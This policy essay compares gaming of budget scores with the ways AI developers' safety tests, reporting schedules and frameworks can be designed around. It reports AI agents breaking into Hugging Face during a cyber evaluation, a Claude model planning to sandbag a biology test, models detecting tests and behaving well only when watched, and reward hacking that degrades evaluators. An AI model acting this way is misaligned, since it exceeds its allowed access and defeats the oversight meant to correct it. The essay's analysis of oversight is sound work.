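| Google DeepMind | Reviews the safety case before an external launch once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and before large internal deployments if the threshold concerns AI research |

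The US provision sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that offered three days of access would apparently still be taking part. A developer could also stay out, because the framework is voluntary. The other regimes combine a release date with at least one other trigger, so a developer cannot avoid them entirely by choosing when to release.

### Use inside the company

Testing a model before release guards against a danger only if the danger comes from releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer was involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, cites the break-in as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

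In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during the development of models at this level, so the company's duties under it start before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computation.

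Some models are never released, so a rule that applied only at release would not cover them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Anthropic's policy covers an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behavior or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy automatically meets this test.

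On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay in training. A training delay postpones the new capability, but during a pause in release, staff may still be using a finished model. If a rule required testing only at release, a longer pause would then mean a longer period without a required test, even if the developer had paused for safety.

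A developer that uses a model internally and postpones its release gets much of the benefit before the assessment is due, which is a little like a timing shift. But the delay usually also reduces at least part of the risk the assessment is meant to measure, because it keeps the model away from millions of people, some of whom might misuse it. By contrast, when Congress moved the 2025 pension insurance premium by a few weeks, across the September 30 end of the fiscal year, hardly anything changed except the score.

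### Seven months between reports

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose the company publishes one report on June 30, with a coverage date of May 31, and the next on December 30. If staff start using a new model on June 1, the June report will not cover it, and a Risk Report may not cover it until December 30, almost seven months later.

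Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance on July 8, 2026. Its next report had a coverage date of July 15 and came out on August 14, using the whole allowance. The company says a fixed coverage date makes a thorough report easier to write because staff don't have to add very recent changes at short notice. Auditors of company accounts also work to a fixed date. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked July 15 to exclude a particular model.

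The separate analyses are supposed to cover the gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. For an internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The company therefore decides when the 30 days begin, and a developer that wanted more time could delay that determination. Legislators have no such choice in CBO's scoring, because the fiscal year always ends on September 30.

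How much a seven-month gap matters depends on how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the longest horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. The right-hand column below uses the slower trend METR reported in March 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

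| Gap between assessments | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |

A developer that reviewed its models every six months under the old trend would now have to do so about every three months to see the same growth between reviews. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours on their new tasks. If the trend continued for six months, the best public models would reach about 86 hours.

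The trend describes successive models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that the horizontal axis of METR's chart shows each model's release date. If a model released in January has a ten-hour horizon, a newer model may have a 32-hour horizon in July, but the January model will not. The calculation therefore indicates how quickly a periodic report falls behind a developer's latest models, not how much a single model improves after release. It may also understate how far behind a report is, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and can take some time to include a new one, while developers may already be using better models internally.

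The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, the horizons would grow between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in six months. However, METR (2026) described the trend in its January update as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

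Growth in time horizon is also a poor measure of growth in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 3.2-fold increase could take a model past a capability threshold or make little difference, depending on where the model started and which skills the threshold concerns.

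### Tools and updates after release

A released model can also become more useful without any change to its parameters. A customer can connect it to better software, give it more time to work on a problem, or have several copies check each other's answers. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

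These gains are hard to measure. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed methods such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning, and estimated that most of them improved a model's results on the relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But that review is three years old, and it includes fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters. METR's trend can't provide a newer figure because it combines the effects of better models and better ways of using them. To measure the effect of tools alone, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks twice, first with the tools available at its release and then with newer ones.

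Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed gradual improvement by calling for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts computation for better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The current policy relies on scheduled Risk Reports instead. These cover every public model, including unchanged ones, but a jump in performance from new tools could go unreported until the next report. The EU Code requires developers to update a model's report when there is reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. Better tools should count as such a reason, if someone notices what they can do.

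Small updates also pose a problem similar to that of successive modifications under the EU's one-third test. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each making a model 10 percent better on some measure. No update looks significant compared with the version before it, but together they improve the model by 61 percent. A rule that compares each update with the last version the developer assessed would eventually catch the change. Anthropic's trigger for public models works roughly this way, comparing a new model with all those whose risks the company has publicly analyzed. Publishing a short analysis with each update would raise the baseline for the next comparison, though outsiders would at least get something to read each time.

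OpenAI responds to frequent updates with automated tests that it can run more often, alongside slower reviews by experts. It says this is partly because it can now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". This approach reduces the temptation to call an update minor to avoid testing, because automated tests take little effort to run. It works less well for dangers that only an expert would think to look for.

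An AI assessment that stops at release resembles a budget score that stops when a tax cut is due to expire, since both the model and the tax cut are likely to continue. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Congress has to vote to extend an expiring tax cut, while a model stays in use unless its developer withdraws it. Legislators in 2003 also chose early expiry dates to fit more tax cuts under a cap, whereas testers have to stop at some point before a model can be released. What customers can do with a model grows over time, which is more like a tax cut that phases in slowly, except that nobody set the schedule in advance.

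### Safeguards promised for later

A developer could also release a model now and rely on safeguards that it plans to finish later. This would be back-loading, like the late savings in the 2013 budget deal.

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with target dates for many of them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. If a Risk Report relies on a safeguard that Anthropic plans to introduce soon, the company has to introduce it or report the change, usually in a later Risk Report. The public might therefore not learn for several months that a safeguard is missing.

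Anthropic delivered at least one promised safeguard early. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find such flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on October 6, after building an automated system and comparing the system's findings with those from bug bounties held between April and September.

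By contrast, Congress postponed the Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive health plans twice and then repealed it. One goal is too few to show that developers keep such promises better than Congress does, and Anthropic judged its own success. The Roadmap is easier to check than a budget score, though, because readers can see the original goal and date next to the outcome. A saving promised in a ten-year score often becomes part of the baseline, and then only a specialist can find out whether it occurred.

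### Short tests and late reports

In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline set by its own policy (Anthropic 2026). The company said the extra days let staff improve how they drew out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, which suggests that the testers were short of time. Anthropic itself reported the delay and gained very little from it. The longer interval matters more, because horizons now grow much faster than they did when the company chose it.

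Competition has also shortened testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true. The report is evidence of commercial pressure, but not of designing around a rule, because OpenAI had no minimum testing period.

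Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to gaming a release date. The company made the model available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. A developer could use the "experimental" label to delay a report while people were already using the model, but companies also use it when they want feedback before finishing a product. Only Google's discussions about the label could show whether it was used to delay the report, and no such evidence has become public.

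### How well the newer triggers work

Regular reports have revealed information that an assessment before release would have missed. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. According to Constantin, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

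A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test its defenses. The gap looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to avoid an assessment, but it shows that periodic reports can include only what the developer knows. Anthropic's February report came out while the filters were off, and the company corrected the record six months later.

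Outside reviewers may catch errors sooner. METR reviewed part of the August report with access to a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a model crosses the main research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

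METR published its review on November 5, nearly four months after the coverage date. By METR's estimate of the trend, the longest time horizons had roughly doubled in the meantime. Anthropic had also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the main research threshold. In early November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, interpreted METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The next scheduled Risk Report is due in mid-February 2027, so the public will depend on separate analyses and outside assessments until then.

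Readers may also find it hard to check the outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. Readers of a CBO score are better placed, since they can at least look up the bill.

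Continuous monitoring avoids the problem of choosing a date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for each stage of a model's life. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, watches their behavior closely once staff begin using them, and guards against misuse after release. A developer cannot escape this monitoring by moving a launch, but it can switch the monitoring off, as happened with Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Someone therefore still has to check that it is running.

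OpenAI has begun to let outsiders do some of that checking. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organizations work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors already inside the company could examine a model soon after staff start using it, without waiting for a release or a report. But OpenAI chose the organizations and can end the pilot, and the assessors will have little to compare their findings with until other developers allow the same access.

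## Fixed tests, checklists and rules that AI developers write themselves

A developer that knows what a test contains can improve its result without changing what the test is meant to measure. In the cyberattack example, a model reached the capability threshold if it broke into twenty of forty simulated networks. To keep the score below twenty, a developer could train the model to refuse tasks involving networks like those forty, even if the model could still attack a real one. It could test six versions of the model and release the one that scored lowest, although most of the difference between their scores was luck. It could run the test with several sets of tools and publish only the lowest result. If the law required only a description of its testing, it could write ten pages about the forty networks without mentioning that few companies have networks like them.

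The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The damage depends on how easily people can raise the score without improving what it measures. For example, moving the due date of the 2025 pension insurance premium took little effort and improved a budget score.

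### Picking the best of many versions

The best-documented AI case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. A high rating brings the model's developer a lot of publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before release. In early 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. The public saw a rating only for the version a company released.

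Any rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so a company that enters many versions and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep a lucky one. To check this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

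The identical copies give a rough idea of how much a company could gain from luck alone. Their margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points if these are the usual 95 percent intervals. The table assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Identical copies entered | Average amount by which the best score exceeds the true rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
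| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The study's simulations produced larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores, which determines the size of the simulated gain. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

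LMArena is probably right that 100 points is too high. But the overlap doesn't refute the complaint, because a company that keeps its best score is exploiting random error. Even 11 points could matter on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more models because they build more. The programmer and blogger Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address, in its first reply, the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. In its longer response, LMArena planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes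 should remove most of the effect of luck on the score. They would not correct for a company picking a version that Arena's voters truly preferred but that was no better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues also studied training toward the test by training a small model three times, with different shares of data from Arena contests. They compared the three versions with a similar model from Meta on 500 difficult Arena questions. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

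| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the exam score. LMArena replies that the experiment is weak evidence about a leaderboard based on human votes, because another AI model judged these answers. The researchers chose the 500 questions because results on them closely track Arena rankings, but they did not show that any company had raised its live rating this way. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

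### When the answers are public

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source software. A model has to fix a reported bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

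Its staff had examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests required a function name that was not given in the problem, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent on the whole set, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

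Some of that score came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the problem.

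The problems and their solutions were on public websites, and developers train their models on huge amounts of public code, so the models could have memorized them without the companies cheating. A test can lose its value this way even if everyone involved wants it to stay useful. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI recommends a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorization.

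OpenAI also says that tracking progress in coding is an important part of its safety framework. In that tracking, memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is, while broken tests make it look less capable.

### Do developers game safety tests?

Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench measure abilities that companies want to advertise. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer in a hurry to release would prefer a low score, and memorized answers would raise it. The leaderboard study is therefore good evidence that companies compete hard for high scores, but only indirect evidence about how they treat safety tests.

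Low scores are also easier to produce than high ones. A model can break into twenty networks only if it has the skill, but it can fail because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. Anthropic's 2024 review, for example, found tests that lacked basic techniques. An outsider could not have told from the scores alone whether the low results came from weak testing or a weak model.

Clearer examples exist outside AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that detected an official test and temporarily reduced emissions. It also mentions smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks. The Volkswagen case comes closest to a safety test because a regulator relied on the result. But Volkswagen deceived the regulator, so this was fraud rather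 than a lawful design-around.

Checklists can fail in less dramatic ways. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in its policy without clearly updating the policy. Tests in another area had not been designed to show the required safety margin, which was that a model should stay below a capability threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that its new autonomy tests were better than the old ones and that nobody yet knew how to measure the margin with confidence.

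The company then dropped several fixed requirements from the policy. Instead of running a set list of tests, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This makes it harder to pass by training for known questions, and it lets staff consider dangers that no one had listed. But a failure is harder to spot than a skipped test, because experts may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and the company making the argument also decides whether it is good enough.

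There is even less public evidence about the documents that the law requires. California's SB 53 and the European Commission's enforcement powers have been in force for less than a year. A developer might satisfy a duty to publish a framework by promising "appropriate" tests at "suitable" intervals, which would commit it to very little. To find out whether developers are doing this, someone would have to compare what a company wrote with what its testers did.

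### A model of effort and incomplete tests

Economists have long argued that employees neglect work their employer doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a well-known mathematical model of this in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies their model to AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in how people evaluate a system.

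Their main result rests on four assumptions. The quality of work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and it has limited effort to spend. Under these assumptions, the system will put less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than its designer would want, or at best the same amount, and the overall result will be worse than it could have been.

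Suppose users of a coding assistant care equally about whether its programs work and whether they are secure, but the evaluation checks only whether they work. The assistant has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation, rather than what users want, drives the assistant's behavior. If the evaluation gives working code the same weight as users do, the assistant acts as if working code had a weight of 1 and security a weight of 1 − λ.

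| λ | Effort on working code | Effort on security | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

At λ = 0.5, security gets less than half the effort it should, but total value falls by only about 5 percent. Someone looking at overall quality could easily miss the shortfall, which is worrying if the neglected part is the one that prevents disasters.

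Wang and Huang concede that the loss shrinks if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful programming may improve both function and security. In a secondary result, they define an index of how strongly the evaluation favors each quality, and claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. That isn't always true, because whether a quality gains or loses effort depends on how its index compares with the others. If working code had a weight of 0.9 in the example's evaluation, its index at λ = 0.5 would be 0.95, but it would still get 78 units of effort instead of 50.

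A second result, which needs a fifth assumption, concerns systems that use many tools. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each pair of tools that interact. If 20 percent of all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 19 things to check and 100 tools create at least 1,090. Testers who could check one thing per tool would cover about half of them with ten tools and 9 percent with 100. The result holds only if testing budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. It also counts every gap equally, though a few may matter far more than the rest.

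Wang and Huang use the term "Goodhart regime" for cases where the evaluation stays fixed and the system only shifts effort toward what it measures. In the "Campbell regime", the system also makes the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work too complicated for evaluators to judge. They conjecture that a system will start to do this once it is capable enough, and that beyond that point greater capability could leave its users worse off. They have not proved either conjecture, and both depend on the assumption that evaluations don't become more effective as systems become more capable.

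In this model, the AI system, rather than the company that built it, responds to the test. Applying the model to developers is an inference, although Holmström and Milgrom's original argument was about people and organizations. If regulators looked only at cyberattack tests, a company might well move staff from monitoring to work on those tests. A company that rewrote the test would be closer to the Campbell regime, as the Senate was when it replaced its baseline in 2025.

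### When a model recognizes a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that recent models can often detect when they are being tested. This could make test results misleading even if the developer is honest.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding assistant that may be trying to insert security flaws. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is malicious and runs 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant inserted a flaw in 1 percent of tasks at random, it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so a clean record would be very reassuring. But an assistant that could tell tests from real work could behave perfectly in the tests and insert flaws later. It would pass every test, so the odds would still be even after 1,000 clean results.

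They also reproduce written reasoning from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, as it took a biology test. According to documents it could see, a high score would prevent its release. It first planned to sandbag, or deliberately score low, by giving some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its honesty, and submitted the correct answers.

A model can recognize a test without its developer having gamed it. The developer would be at fault if it knew that the model behaved better under observation and published the clean results without saying so, or if it trained the model to behave well only in situations that look like tests. Regulators need to distinguish these cases because penalties may deter a dishonest company but don't make a test harder for a model to recognize.

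### Anthropic's pause commitment

A developer that finds its own safety framework too demanding can also change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment.

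Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

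Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful ones would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

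Anthropic also considered defining the later safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Such a definition would have been a design-around, and it might have attracted less attention than changing the rule. Because the company changed the rule openly, outsiders could at least see what it had given up.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely considered its revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy a broken promise, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But a reader commenting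 on the essay recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Both sides have a point, since the text allowed revision but people had good reason to believe Anthropic would not use that freedom to remove the central commitment. A promise to pause regardless of competitors is most valuable when competitors keep developing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because it expected them to.

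Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors' progress and safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but it would decide at the time.

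### Moving a threshold, then crossing it

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which is now met if AI fully replaces the company's researchers at a competitive cost or helps double the pace of AI progress.

Under the July revision, AI tools do not meet the second condition just by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI models by 9 each year. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two years of progress into one, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Now suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI tools, and the tools kept it steady at 9. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, since 3 × 3 is 9. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that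 keeps accelerating.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the revised threshold, which counts against the suspicion that the revision was a way to avoid the threshold as the company's models approached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for investors, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

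The two statements are compatible, but the difference may matter. The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model covered by the Risk Report has itself crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy might not require that review for current models if a decision is based on future ones.

The rule changes were at least easy to find. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of differences from the previous one, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the updated thresholds near the beginning. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

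Anthropic has been more cautious since February than its critics might have expected. In November it paused releases of new advanced models, which its remaining commitments may not have required. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic is relying on willingness for now, since its website still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2, and the company can apparently end the pause without changing a rule.

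### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI wrote an exception into its Preparedness Framework in advance, under which it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the release has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match competitors.

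But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the requirement to stay ahead of the other developer is weak. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's stood at 80, and a competitor released a dangerous model at 30. OpenAI could drop to 50 and still be well ahead. If a third company had a similar clause, it could then justify 45. Each company would be responding to a real change and giving the next a reason to follow. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a small reduction by one company may look harmless when others are already taking larger risks.

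### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer misleads the public about its compliance or fails to follow its own framework. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer can generally weaken its framework if it explains why and follows the weaker version.

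Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have to record what they change in their framework and why, and send the updated version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Act also requires them to reduce systemic risks whatever their framework contains, so a company that weakened its framework could comply with its own rules and still break the law.

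These duties may not cover the promises that drew the most attention. Anthropic says it meets its legal obligations through separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as its framework under SB 53, the company could remove a commitment from the voluntary policy without having to justify the change under that law. In February, it nonetheless published its reasons for changing the policy.

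## Does the comparison hold, and which fixes carry over?

Budget history gives some reason to expect that AI developers will design around their assessments. The argument needs four premises:

1. The party under assessment controls the form and timing of what the assessor examines.
2. A large consequence depends on which side of a fixed line the result falls.
3. Effects beyond the line count for little.
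4. The assessor cannot use judgment to correct a misleading result.

If all four are true, moving an effect past the cutoff brings the same reward as eliminating it and is usually easier. This is an inference from the budget cases, and it is only about the incentive. A developer might still not act on it because its staff worry about the harm or because getting caught would be embarrassing.

### Control over form and timing

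The drafters of a bill choose every date in it. They can revise the bill after seeing a confidential estimate, and they know in advance how moving a payment will change the score. An AI developer has similar control over how much computation it uses, when it releases a model and which version it submits for testing.

A developer has much less control over what its model can do. Nobody knows exactly how good a model will be at cyberattacks before training it, and a competitor's launch may decide the release date. A developer therefore cannot plan a test result the way a drafter plans a score. But it can run the test privately, see the result and then decide what to release, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The objection does not apply to compute thresholds, because a developer chooses the size of a training run as freely as a senator chooses a start date.

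### What depends on the line

In Congress, a lot can depend on a score. Sarin reports that members often refuse to vote before seeing it, and quotes a drafter as saying that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score". In reconciliation, a provision that breaks the Byrd rule needs 60 votes to survive instead of a simple majority.

Crossing a compute threshold has milder effects. The developer has to test, report on and protect the model, but can still sell it. Capability thresholds can matter more, since crossing one may delay a valuable product, but most are in frameworks that the companies wrote and can change.

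The premise is therefore weaker for AI than for budgets, at least for now. That would change if legislators made release depend on a test. If the law banned any model that broke into twenty of the forty simulated networks, a developer could lose its whole product over the twentieth break-in and would badly want a reason to discount it.

### What counts beyond the line

A legislator who hides a cost in year eleven will probably never have to answer for it. But an AI company could face lawsuits and lose customers if its lightly tested model helps someone shut down a power grid, whatever the thresholds were. Companies therefore have a reason to care about harms that no assessment counts.

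A company's financial reason to avoid causing harm is weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people. Victims may also be unable to trace an attack to a particular model.

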